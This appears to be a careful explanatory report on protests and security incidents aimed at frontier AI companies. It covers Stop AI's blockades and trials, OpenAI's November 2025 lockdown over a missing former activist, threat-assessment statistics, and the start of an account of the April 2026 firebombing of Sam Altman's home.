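# Threats and security incidents targeting frontier AI companies and their staff

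## AI companies, protest groups and the kinds of security incident

Frontier AI companies are the firms that develop the most capable general AI models. Most of the incidents involve four of them: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk's xAI. Protesters began blocking OpenAI's doors in 2024. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after callers told police that a man who had just left a protest group was threatening to murder people there. In April 2026, an attacker threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. News stories often cover the sit-ins and the violence together, but readers can't judge whether the two are related without knowing who the protesters are and what happened in each event.

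Most of the protests and security incidents happened in San Francisco, mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there. Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, also attributes this to the city's long history as a home of American counterculture. In March 2026 a campaign called Stop the AI Race rallied outside Anthropic and then marched to the offices of OpenAI and xAI, as Futurism reported. Some campaigners have moved to be near the companies. The two founders of Stop AI, the local group that most often blocks doors, came from Miami and Seattle. One police department, one district attorney and a handful of local newsrooms produced much of the record, so a change in the practices of any of them could look like a change in the number of incidents.

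Many of the protesters are motivated by the claim that AI could kill everyone. The companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, meaning systems that outdo people at every task, from science to military strategy. Engineers train such a system on data and rewards rather than writing it line by line, and nobody can yet tell from the resulting billions of numbers what goals it will pursue. If its goals differ from human ones, and it is better than people at achieving them, people may be unable to stop it. Connor Leahy of the advocacy group ControlAI gives a version of this argument in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, and points out that in 2023 Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Experts disagree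 about how likely this is. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026). Some activists go much further and say it could happen soon. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher in Stop AI, spoke in November 2025 of a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. These timelines affect tactics, because someone who thinks the danger is decades away can wait for legislation.

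### How Stop AI split from PauseAI

PauseAI is the older group. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and it held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). The group took its name from a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI development. The institute, a nonprofit, is now PauseAI's largest single funder. Holly Elmore leads a separate organisation, PauseAI US, in Berkeley.

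Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI. Both wanted to use civil disobedience, which means breaking a law openly and without violence to press a demand. Reichstadter had done so in 2022, when he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. PauseAI's code of conduct forbids violence and also requires members to obey the law, which ruled out civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The two men launched Stop AI in 2024.

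Stop AI, the newer group, wants a permanent international ban, not just a pause, on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) and superintelligence. Its methods resemble those of British climate groups such as Extinction Rebellion, some of whose members have since mentored it. Stop AI and PauseAI have the same stated rule on violence but disagree about trespass.

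Stop AI is a small group that consisted mostly of people who had once shared a house in West Oakland, and its press conferences in 2026 drew about 20 supporters. Its membership is hard to determine. Morgan writes that Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, while Stop AI later wrote that it had removed both founders during 2025. Yet he stood beside Kaufmyn at the group's press conference on the opening day of her trial in 2026, and Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) described him as currently affiliated. The group expelled Kirchner in November 2025 after he allegedly struck its new leader, Matthew Hall, and Kirchner then disappeared.

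### Blockades, a subpoena and the courts

The first charges came from three blockades in the autumn of 2024. According to a Stop AI notice to supporters, protesters blocked the road in front of an OpenAI office on 12 September and the entrance to another on 24 September and 21 October. The group gave a trial date of 6 January 2025 and correctly predicted that it would be postponed.

The action that led to a conviction took place on 22 February 2025. Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the front door handles of OpenAI's headquarters, and he, Kaufmyn and others sat down in front. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), OpenAI called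 911, officers offered to let the protest continue if the group moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, and the protesters refused. Police arrested three people and cut the chain. Levy (2025) reported that the activists had chained themselves to the doors to keep employees from getting to work, but in the other two accounts the chain was on the doors and the protesters were not attached to it.

A judge barred Reichstadter from OpenAI's premises after one of these arrests. He then began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on 1 September 2025, demanding that the company stop its work and that Amodei meet him. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, started another hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London and ended it on the advice of two doctors after a fainting episode. Reichstadter continued for 30 days, taking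 vitamins and electrolytes, but Amodei did not respond. Levy counted the strike among Stop AI's actions, though by Morgan's dates Reichstadter had already left the group.

On 3 November 2025, an investigator for the San Francisco Public Defender jumped onto the stage of a San Francisco theatre to serve Altman with a subpoena, an order to testify, for the Stop AI trial, according to *Sam Altman apparently subpoenaed moments into SF talk with Steve Kerr* (Simon and Council, 2025). Altman had just sat down for a public conversation. The man held out a sheet of paper and mentioned the public defender's office. The host stepped between them, security led the man away and the audience booed. The office said its investigators had first tried to serve the subpoena at OpenAI's headquarters and through its online portal. At a hearing on 21 November, the judge left Altman's objections for the trial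 judge to decide, and a court quashed the subpoena in December.

At that November hearing, the trial was moved to 5 December, and it was later moved again to 29 January 2026. The judge also issued a warrant for Kirchner's arrest because he failed to appear. OpenAI locked its offices the same day. Reichstadter announced on X that he would protest at OpenAI again. He did so on Thursday 4 December, the day before the trial was due to start, and police booked him into the county jail for allegedly violating the stay-away order. He was still being held without bond the next day.

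Kaufmyn went to trial first, in 2026. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses an unlawful act done to prevent a greater harm, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified as an expert. On 9 June, the San Francisco District Attorney announced that the jury had convicted her of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. The last two need not involve violence. In California, an unlawful assembly can be any two people who gather to commit an unlawful act, and the offence of refusing to disperse covers such gatherings as well as riots.

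Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail, which credits would cut to seven, along with fines and an order to stay 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Mishaan said in the article that the judge had dismissed the business-interference count on First Amendment grounds, which would leave three convictions. Kaufmyn was due to begin her term on 14 August. Democracy Now! introduced her as believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI development. Reichstadter had been in the same jail eight months earlier, so it is safer to describe Kaufmyn as the first to serve a sentence.

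The other two prosecutions have no reported verdict. Reichstadter was awaiting trial in February 2026, and Kirchner was still missing that April. When Kaufmyn was sentenced to jail, she was still the only Stop AI defendant to have stood trial in the city. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, reported that more than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic's headquarters when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and that police arrested Reichstadter and three others for blocking the entrance. Four days later a 22-year-old began a new hunger strike there, which reached its tenth day on 2 December, according to Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*.

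### Five kinds of event

Lawful protest expresses a demand by legal means, such as a march, a sidewalk picket or a hunger strike on public ground. It is still lawful protest if it is loud or frightens employees who have read about other incidents.

Unlawful but nonviolent protest breaks a law to press a demand, without using or threatening force against anyone. The February 2025 blockade fits this category, even though it involved a chained door. The offices were closed, no report describes anyone shut in or hurt, and none of the four counts against Kaufmyn alleged violence or a threat. The blockade would not fit if the chain had held people inside, because restraining someone's freedom of movement is false imprisonment in California, a separate crime against a person. San Francisco prosecutors brought that charge over a 2024 protest that blocked the Golden Gate Bridge. Those defendants received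 jail time, according to KALW's *Pro-Palestine protestors get jail time for 2024 Golden Gate Bridge demonstration* (2026); one of their lawyers objected that no district attorney had charged earlier bridge protests that way. An occupation also fits this category if the occupiers only stay put. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, describes 13 students whom police removed from OpenAI's Washington office after two hours in August 2026. The headline's word "storming" is unnecessarily strong for a sit-in that ended with police carrying people out.

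A threat is a statement or act that expresses an intention to harm someone, whether or not the person means it or is able to do it. The crime is narrower. Section 422 of California's Penal Code, the criminal threats law, requires a prosecutor to prove five things:

1. The defendant wilfully threatened a crime that would kill someone or cause great bodily injury.
2. The defendant made the threat in speech, in writing or electronically, and intended it as a threat. An intention to carry it out is unnecessary.
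3. The threat, on its face and in its circumstances, was "so unequivocal, unconditional, immediate, and specific" that it conveyed a serious purpose and an immediate prospect of being carried out.
4. The threat put the person threatened in sustained fear for their own safety or their immediate family's.
5. That fear was reasonable.

In *People v. Bolin* (1998), the California Supreme Court held that a threat can count as "unconditional" even if it states a condition. "Stop this work or I will kill you," for example, can still convey a serious purpose. A threat to damage an empty building does not meet the first element, though other laws may cover it.

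An employee might receive a message reading "I hope you all die before you finish it." The message expresses a wish but no intention to cause harm, so it is not a threat in the ordinary sense, and a prosecutor would struggle with the first and third elements. Context could change that, since the same words under a photograph of the employee's front door, sent by someone who had stood there, imply much more than a wish. A security team may have reason to keep the message even without that context, because threat assessment, the practice of judging from behaviour whether a person is moving towards an attack, covers far more than crimes. But a company that counts such messages as threats will report more threats than a court would recognise.

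Stalking and harassment depend on repeated conduct. California's stalking law, section 646.9, covers anyone who wilfully and maliciously harasses a person, or repeatedly follows them, and also makes a credible threat intended to put them in reasonable fear for their own or their family's safety. The law defines harassment as a course of conduct directed at a particular person that seriously alarms or torments them and serves no legitimate purpose. One hostile email does not meet that definition, but fifty to the same engineer might, even if none contains a threat. A stalking charge would still require a credible threat. A monthly picket outside a headquarters is also repeated conduct, but it is directed at a company and has an evident purpose.

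An attack is the use or attempted use of force against a person or place. It counts as targeted violence when the attacker chose the victim or site beforehand. The firebombing of Altman's home meets the definition of an attack whatever a jury decides about intent. On 5 May 2026, the man accused of it pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, Newsday (2026) reported. His lawyer has called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In April 2026, the month of the firebombing, an unknown person fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note reading "no data centers", according to a Journal report quoted by Slashdot. That was also an attack, apparently over AI infrastructure, but its target was not an AI company.

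Serving the subpoena fits none of the five kinds of incident. The theatre audience thought a stranger was rushing at a chief executive, but legally he was delivering court papers. First impressions are a poor guide to what happened, and so is a person's past. Kirchner had taken part in blockades before anyone reported a threat from him, and the later report of a threat does not change what the blockades were.

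### The UnitedHealthcare killing

On 4 December 2024 a gunman shot and killed Brian Thompson, chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, outside a Manhattan hotel where its parent company was about to meet investors. Investigators found the words "delay", "deny" and "depose" on ammunition at the scene, echoing a phrase critics use about insurers that refuse claims. Police arrested Luigi Mangione five days later. He pleaded not guilty to state charges that month and to federal charges in April 2025.

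Executives in other industries took the case personally because Thompson was hardly known to the public and was apparently targeted for his position rather than over any personal dispute. Anyone who runs a company that many people blame for something could imagine being in his place, and AI executives could do so more easily than most because they have said publicly that their products might end in catastrophe. Executives were also unsettled when strangers praised the killing online and gave money to Mangione's defence, which suggested that the next attacker could expect admirers. That is also why some suspects invoke the case, since the name "Luigi" alone now conveys the idea of violence against a chief executive as punishment for what the company does. Such a reference shows where someone found a model, but it does not establish that they meant to follow it, and it must still meet the legal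 tests for a threat.

### Incidents by date

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 Sept 2024 | Stop AI blocks the road outside an OpenAI office | Unlawful, nonviolent protest |
| 24 Sept and 21 Oct 2024 | Stop AI blocks an OpenAI entrance | Unlawful, nonviolent protest |
| 22 Feb 2025 | Protesters chain OpenAI's doors; police arrest three | Unlawful, nonviolent protest |
| Sept 2025 | Hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Lawful protest |
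| 3 Nov 2025 | Public defender's investigator serves Altman with a subpoena on stage | Lawful service of court papers |
| 21 Nov 2025 | OpenAI locks its San Francisco offices | Reported threat |
| 4 Dec 2025 | Reichstadter returns to OpenAI; police jail him | Protest in alleged breach of a court order |
| March 2026 | Stop the AI Race marches on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Lawful protest |
| 10 April 2026 | Firebomb at Altman's home, then an incident at OpenAI's headquarters; accused pleads not guilty | Attack |
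| April 2026 | Unknown person shoots at an Indianapolis councilman's home | Attack; no AI company targeted |
| 10 Aug 2026 | Police remove 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office | Unlawful, nonviolent protest |
| 19 Nov 2026 | Police arrest four for blocking Anthropic's doors | Unlawful, nonviolent protest (alleged) |
| From 23 Nov 2026 | New hunger strike outside Anthropic; day ten on 2 Dec | Lawful protest |

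## The threat that led OpenAI to lock its offices in November 2025

On Friday 21 November 2025, OpenAI ordered staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after it received information that an activist from Stop AI wanted to hurt them. The activist was Sam Kirchner, 27, who had co-founded the group the year before and had just lost his place in it. Kirchner had disappeared before OpenAI locked its doors, and no attack followed that day. He has not given his own account, and most of what is public about his intentions comes from people who had fallen out with him that week, though several were also friends who were worried about him.

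### The dispute inside Stop AI

Stop AI had elected Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko, as its leader that autumn. Until then, the group's message had been about extinction, and one banner read "AI Will Kill Us All". Hall wanted to talk about other harms as well, because he thought people shut down when they become too scared. According to Morgan, Kirchner apparently took this as a retreat. Kirchner's friends told Morgan that he was under great stress and consumed by the thought of AI harming his sister.

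The quarrel broke out on Sunday 16 November, at a meeting to plan a demonstration. Hall and Wynd Kaufmyn, another organiser, have said that Kirchner objected to the wording of the group's messages and walked out. He later returned and asked for access to the group's money. Hall refused, and he says Kirchner then hit him several times in the head. Kaufmyn did not see the alleged assault, but she went with Hall to a hospital, where staff examined him for concussion. SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search* also mentions a dispute over who controlled the group's social media. No court has tested Hall's allegation.

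Hall also recalled Kirchner telling him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". These are the most quoted words in the case, but the only source for them is Hall's memory of a conversation with someone who had allegedly just beaten him. Even if Hall remembered them exactly, they don't specify a victim or an act. Kirchner apologised afterwards, and Stop AI wrote that he had accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done.

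The group blocked his access to its funds, expelled him and told the police that it feared for AI developers. Hall and Kaufmyn said that members first called the police on the Monday and that nothing came of it. For the next few days they handled the matter privately.

Reporters have blurred the question of whether Kirchner wanted the money for a weapon. City Journal reported that Hall had refused to let him buy one with the group's funds. According to Stop AI's own, more cautious statement, which Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* reprints at length, Kirchner demanded money, and his behaviour and remarks about nonviolence made Hall "fear that he might procure a weapon". So Hall was guessing at what Kirchner might do, and nobody has quoted Kirchner asking for a weapon.

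### The morning of 21 November

Members of Stop AI were still in contact with Kirchner on the evening of Thursday 20 November. The group later wrote that it did not believe then that he posed an immediate threat, or that he had a weapon or the means to get one. Shortly before 4 am on Friday, he posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*, places the post before the lockdown, which fits the hour of the post, although KQED placed it after the group's public statement of 22 November.

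Kirchner was due in court that Friday over the blockades of OpenAI's offices. A Stop AI press release, which Techdirt found, had listed him as a speaker at an 8 am press conference on the courthouse steps and quoted him on a "legal and moral obligation" to stop OpenAI. Kaufmyn and Reichstadter spoke to reporters before the hearing. Kirchner missed the hearing, and Judge Maria Evangelista issued the warrant for his arrest in the blockade case. The warrant did not accuse him of threatening anyone.

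Members of the group went to Kirchner's home in West Oakland and found it unlocked and empty. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, wrote that Kirchner had left his phone and laptop behind. His bicycle and camping gear were gone, according to Morgan. He might have left his phone to avoid being traced while planning an attack, or because he wanted to be alone in the hills for a while. Kaufmyn suspected that he was camping.

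On Thursday night the group had thought Kirchner was no immediate danger, but it changed its mind after learning that his home was empty. On Friday it contacted the police again and warned security staff at the large US companies trying to build superintelligence. Some of the warnings about Kirchner therefore came from the same protest group that had repeatedly blocked OpenAI's doors.

At around 11 am, San Francisco police received a 911 report of a man making threats near OpenAI's offices in Mission Bay, according to Hoodline's *Alleged Threat Sends OpenAI's Mission Bay HQ Into Lockdown* (2025), an AI-assisted local story that drew on other outlets. Goldman later reported that callers told the police Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people". According to logs on Citizen, an app that relays police radio, officers named a suspect and mentioned reports that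 he might have bought weapons and might be considering other OpenAI sites.

The radio traffic is the only source for the reported purchase of weapons. It is weak evidence because dispatchers pass on what callers tell them before anyone has checked it, so that officers arrive prepared for the worst. Hoodline reported that investigators were looking into the purchase. KQED, Morgan and Goldman, writing two weeks, three months and five months later, do not report that police confirmed a purchase or found a weapon. They also do not report that anyone saw Kirchner near an OpenAI office that morning, though the first accounts of a man "making threats near" the building could give that impression.

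The 911 call, the police radio, OpenAI's internal alert and Stop AI's statement may largely reflect one source rather than four. Morgan reported that a Stop AI member called the police, the radio traffic repeated what callers had said, and Stop AI had also taken steps to warn the companies directly. If OpenAI's information came from Stop AI, or from police who had spoken to Stop AI, its alert is not evidence of anything beyond the group's own fears. But the claim about murdering people goes further than anything the group has said in public. Stop AI wrote the next day that it was "unaware of any specific threat that has been issued", and its members told Morgan the same months later. Either a caller knew something that the group's leaders did not, or a caller's fear about what Kirchner might do had become, by the time police recorded it, a report of what he had said he would do. Recordings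 of the calls could settle this, but nobody has published them.

### OpenAI's messages to staff

WIRED first reported the lockdown that day, quoting messages from OpenAI's internal Slack channels. An employee wrote that an activist from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and had been to the company's San Francisco sites before, as Wilkins recounts. A senior member of the global security team added that "there is no indication of active threat activity" and that the company was taking measured precautions while continuing its assessment.

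Security staff circulated three photographs of the man and asked employees to report any sighting. They told employees to stay inside, to take off their badges at the door if they did leave, and to avoid clothes with the OpenAI logo. The badge advice only made sense if people could still leave, so the lockdown evidently restricted movement in and out of the buildings without sealing them.

The messages were worded more carefully than much of what came later. Expressing an interest in hurting someone is vaguer than threatening murder, and the security team told staff that it had seen no sign of an attack in progress. These statements are consistent, because a company can have good reason to worry about a person without evidence that he is on his way.

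The public record does not show when or why OpenAI lifted the lockdown. Hoodline reported the following day that precautions were still in place and no arrest had been confirmed, and later coverage by KQED, Morgan and Goldman gives neither the time nor the reason. Since the police had not found Kirchner, OpenAI must have lifted the order without knowing where he was.

### The search

Stop AI named Kirchner on X on 22 November. It disavowed his actions "in the strongest possible terms" and said he might be a danger to himself or others. It said it was speaking publicly to reach companies it had not yet warned. In a separate post, quoted by Techdirt, it asked him to let the group know he was safe and told him that, as far as it knew, he had not yet done anything irreversible. Ellen wrote that he hoped Kirchner was alive. John Sherman, a podcast host who had interviewed Kirchner, publicly begged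 him not to use violence. PauseAI condemned Kirchner's actions and stressed that it had no affiliation with him.

It was still unclear at this stage whether Kirchner was the man in the 911 report, though City Journal and Wilkins both said he was. By early December, KQED was reporting that the authorities believed the threats had come from him, and the San Francisco Standard, in a story that Techdirt quotes, reported that police were still searching for him and warning that he could be armed and dangerous. The authorities' belief carries some weight because they had heard the calls, but the coverage describes no charge against Kirchner over the alleged threats.

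Hall, the man Kirchner had allegedly beaten, spent two and a half weeks looking for him in the hills and alleys of the Bay Area. He told SFGATE he feared that anguish over AI might drive Kirchner to violence, and that Kirchner might himself come to harm. Members of the group told SFGATE that the court had voided their subpoena of Sam Altman because Kirchner missed the hearing where it was to be discussed. But KQED reported that, at the same hearing, Evangelista left the subpoena for the trial judge to decide.

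The group's last public event of 2025 was a vigil at San Francisco City Hall, away from the AI companies. Members held lanterns and prayed for the protection of every human life, including the lives of the companies' employees. Kaufmyn told Morgan that Stop AI had been trying to understand what had happened and to build a culture in which members look after one another. The group also began to talk more about job loss, surveillance and autonomous weapons, and less about doom. Some of these changes had begun before Kirchner left, and he had apparently objected to them.

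Kirchner was still missing when Morgan wrote in February 2026 and when Goldman wrote in April. At the opening of Kaufmyn's trial that year, Gazetteer SF reported that nobody in Stop AI had seen Kirchner since he vanished. When a reporter asked about him, Kaufmyn turned to the camera streaming the event and asked Kirchner to get in touch. The latest dated account of Kirchner is *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה* (קאהאן, 2026), a Hebrew-language report from 13 July 2026 that draws on the Wall Street Journal and still describes him as having vanished.

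According to the dates that Stop AI and KQED give, Kirchner was gone by the morning of 21 November, before OpenAI locked its offices and before anyone had published his name. So the manhunt did not cause him to disappear, although it may have given him a reason to stay away. Gazetteer SF instead wrote that he vanished in December, after the police had warned about him.

### Making a threat and posing one

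Threat assessment professionals distinguish between making a threat and posing one. A person makes a threat by telling someone they intend to do harm, and poses one by actually moving towards an attack. Someone can do either without the other. For example, a man may email a company every week to say he will burn it down but never prepare to do it, while someone who has bought petrol and studied the entrances may tell nobody.

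The distinction owes much of its influence to a US Secret Service study by the psychologist Robert Fein and the agent Bryan Vossekuil, who published their main findings in *Assassination in the United States* (1999). The Secret Service, which protects presidents, wanted to know whether it was watching the right people. Fein and Vossekuil tried to examine everyone known to have attacked a prominent public figure in the United States since 1949, or to have come close to doing so, and found 83 people. They studied investigators' files and court records and interviewed some of the 83 in person. Fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or the police beforehand. Many more had revealed something of their intentions to a relative, friend or colleague, or in a diary.

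This finding makes a worried friend's report more valuable than it looks. An agency that waits for threatening letters will miss most attackers, but people who know the attackers might warn it about some of them.

The study doesn't measure how likely a threatener is to attack, though people often cite it as if it did. Fein and Vossekuil began with attackers and looked back to see how many had made threats. To measure that likelihood, they would have had to follow threateners forward, including the great majority who did nothing. The study also has limits when applied to a technology company, because its targets were mostly politicians and celebrities and its cases came from before social media, when people usually had to mail or telephone a threat to somebody. People can now voice violent thoughts in public with almost no effort, so the share of attackers who have said something alarming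 online may be higher today, and so may the share of harmless people who have done the same.

In its statement of 22 November, Stop AI said that it knew of no specific threat but that Kirchner might be dangerous. These claims are consistent, because a person can pose a threat without having made one.

It is also unclear whether Kirchner committed the crime of making a criminal threat. The remark about nonviolence that Hall remembers falls well short of California's definition, because it does not threaten a particular crime against anyone. The reported words about murdering people at OpenAI come much closer, but a prosecutor would have to prove that Kirchner said them and meant them as a threat. His intent would be difficult to prove if, in despair, he said them to a friend with no thought that OpenAI's employees would ever hear of them. These legal questions had little bearing on what OpenAI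 should have done at 11 am, because a security team has to estimate danger and can't wait for the proof a court would need.

### What OpenAI had to go on

In 1998 Fein and Vossekuil wrote a guide for police based on their findings. It advises investigators to ask about a person's behaviour and circumstances as well as their words. The table applies some questions of that kind to what people had reported about Kirchner by around midday on 21 November and to what Stop AI wrote the next day about its thinking that week. OpenAI's security team may have had only part of this information.

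| Question | Reasons for concern | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Has he told anyone what he intends? | Callers reported that he would "murder people"; Hall said he had given up on nonviolence | Stop AI knew of no specific threat |
| Has he recently suffered a serious loss? | He had lost his place in the group he co-founded, and he faced a trial | He had apologised and stayed in contact until Thursday evening |
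| Does he have a history with the target? | He had protested at OpenAI repeatedly and knew the site | The protests were nonviolent |
| Has he used violence? | Hall alleged an assault five days earlier | It arose from a quarrel between colleagues, with no weapon reported |
| Does he have a weapon? | Police radio mentioned a possible purchase | Stop AI had thought on Thursday that he had none |
| Do people who know him fear he will act? | Members warned the police and the companies | Some thought he had gone camping, or feared for his own safety |
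| Where is he? | Missing, with his phone left at home | No reported sighting near OpenAI |

The report about murder is the most alarming entry and one of the least certain. Without it, OpenAI would still have known of a man with a grievance against the company who had allegedly turned violent that week, lost his standing among his friends, and disappeared on the morning of a court date. Those friends were frightened enough to call the police on someone they cared about. That would have justified some precaution. An anonymous call about murder would have been a much weaker reason to act on its own, because anyone can make such a call about anyone.

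People also read old remarks differently once a person is under suspicion. In a podcast in October 2024, Kirchner had said "I'm willing to DIE for this" and that he wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with attempted murder. Techdirt, whose writer is a longstanding critic of the AI safety movement, presents such remarks as signs of radicalisation. They show how desperate he felt, but a willingness to die for a cause is common among hunger strikers and other nonviolent protesters, and asking a prosecutor to bring charges means working through the law. Someone who heard the remarks in 2024 would have had little reason to predict what his friends came to fear a year later.

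### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are so rare that even a good method of spotting attackers will mostly pick out people who would never have hurt anyone. A worked example shows how this happens, using invented numbers that are not estimates about Kirchner or threats to AI companies.

Suppose security teams receive reports of threats by 100,000 people, and 1 in 1,000 of those people would go on to attack. That makes 100 future attackers and 99,900 others. Suppose the teams use a screen, such as a set of questions, that flags 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

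- The screen flags 90 of the 100 attackers and misses 10.
- It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 others.
- In total it flags 5,085 people, of whom 90 are attackers. That is about 1 in 57.

So a flagged person is almost 18 times as likely to attack as the average person reported, but is still very probably harmless. People tend to grasp one of these facts and forget the other. Catching every attacker would barely help, since only 1 flagged person in 51 would then be an attacker. Flagging fewer harmless people would help far more. If the screen wrongly flagged 1% of them instead of 5%, about 1 flagged person in 12 would be an attacker.

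Locking the doors can make sense even if the chance of an attack is 1 in 57. Suppose a lockdown takes an hour of work from each of 1,000 employees, since most can keep working at their desks, and would halve the harm done by an attack. On average, it then saves more working time than it uses if an attack would otherwise take more than 113,000 hours, or about 57 working years. Two people killed in their mid-thirties would lose roughly that much working time, which is a very small part of what they would lose. People reason the same way when they leave a building for a fire alarm that is probably false.

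The calculation is weak because it ignores timing. The figure of 1 in 57 is the chance that a flagged person will attack at some time, but a lockdown protects people only for an afternoon. If only one attacker in ten would strike that afternoon, the attack would have to be ten times as harmful to justify the same lockdown. A security team therefore needs some reason to think that the danger is greatest now. OpenAI's team had one because Kirchner had disappeared within the past day and callers were describing a plan to go to the offices.

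Evidence about a particular person can also change the odds a great deal. Suppose, again with an invented number, that an assault followed by a sudden disappearance is ten times as common among flagged people who will attack as among flagged people who won't. The chance that someone with that history will attack rises from about 2% to about 15%. A careful assessor would check that the screen had not already counted the assault, since counting it twice would inflate the result. Treating the police radio and the company's alert as separate confirmation could also inflate it, because both may come from the same callers.

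The argument for a lockdown weakens as the hours pass. Each extra hour disrupts work about as much as the last, but an attack during that hour becomes less likely once the police are looking for the suspect and staff know his face. A company can't keep its doors locked until it is certain the threat has passed. In this case, OpenAI would have been waiting for more than seven months. At some point a company has to switch to precautions it can sustain, such as showing guards a photograph of the suspect.

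### The cost of a false alarm

Nobody can yet say whether the alarm of 21 November was false, though it burdened people either way. Kirchner did not attack OpenAI that day, but that does not show that he never intended to. He might have changed his mind because of the warnings.

The lost time was probably the least of the harm to staff. They also learned that a man might want to kill them because of where they worked, and that they should hide where they worked when out on the street. Repeated lockdowns would bring a different danger. If OpenAI locked its offices for every person the hypothetical screen flagged, employees would sit through more than 50 needless lockdowns for each necessary one, and many would stop taking the order seriously long before the necessary one came.

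Kirchner had much more to lose. OpenAI sent his photograph to its employees, officers named him on a radio channel that the public can follow, and his own group publicly accused him of assault. The police warning that he could be armed and dangerous may have been prudent, but it also raised the risk that an officer expecting a gun would shoot him even if he was unarmed. His friends already feared that he might harm himself. If he simply went camping, he would have come back to find himself known across the country for a threat he may never have made.

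His friends took a risk too when they called. The Secret Service study suggests that people close to an attacker are often the first to hear something, so a security team depends on them to speak up. They will be less willing to do so if they expect a call for help to end in a manhunt. Stop AI seems to have felt this conflict, since in its public statements it both warns the companies about Kirchner and tells him he can still come home.

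## The April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters

Early on Friday 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to the top of the driveway gate. Less than an hour and a half later, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters with a jug of kerosene, and police arrested him there. He is accused of both incidents. Nobody was hurt at either place. OpenAI had received a warning in November 2025 that was not followed by an attack, but no report describes anyone warning the company about Moreno-Gama.

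Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to all the state charges. His lawyers have publicly discussed his intent and how ill he was, rather than whether the police arrested the right man. The most detailed official account is the affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), which an FBI agent swore on 13 April to obtain a federal arrest warrant. Such a warrant requires probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that someone committed a crime, which is far less than the proof a jury needs. The agent also stated that the affidavit omits facts that weren't needed for the warrant, so the FBI may have known more than it includes.

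### The journey from Texas

Moreno-Gama lived in Spring, a Houston suburb, where he worked part-time at a pizzeria and attended a community college. His lawyer says he had no criminal history. He had posted in PauseAI's online forum, though the group says he had no role in it.

The affidavit states only that Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas to California. Heather Trevisan, an assistant district attorney, gave a fuller account at a bail hearing in May, covered in Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home will remain*. She told the judge that he had planned for weeks, and that he rented a car, got a gun and ammunition, drove to California, found Altman and his business, and bought kerosene. Trevisan was arguing that he should stay in jail, and the coverage gives no date for any of these steps. The dates could matter a good deal at trial because a person's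 mental state can change a lot over several weeks.

His last few days before the attack are better documented. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained records of the investigation, which *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises. Moreno-Gama checked into a San Francisco hotel on 6 April. He spent the night of 8 April at another hotel in Redding, about 200 miles to the north, and checked back into the first one on 9 April. The authorities have not said why he went to Redding or what he did there. He might have been meeting someone, having second thoughts, or behaving erratically. The trip at least suggests that he did not go straight to his target after reaching San Francisco.

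### The morning of 10 April

According to the affidavit, Moreno-Gama threw the lit device at about 3:37 am. Security cameras recorded a person in a dark hoodie approaching the driveway, throwing it and running away. The device landed on top of a metal gate and started a small fire, according to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). DW wrote that guards had reportedly put the fire out by the time firefighters arrived.

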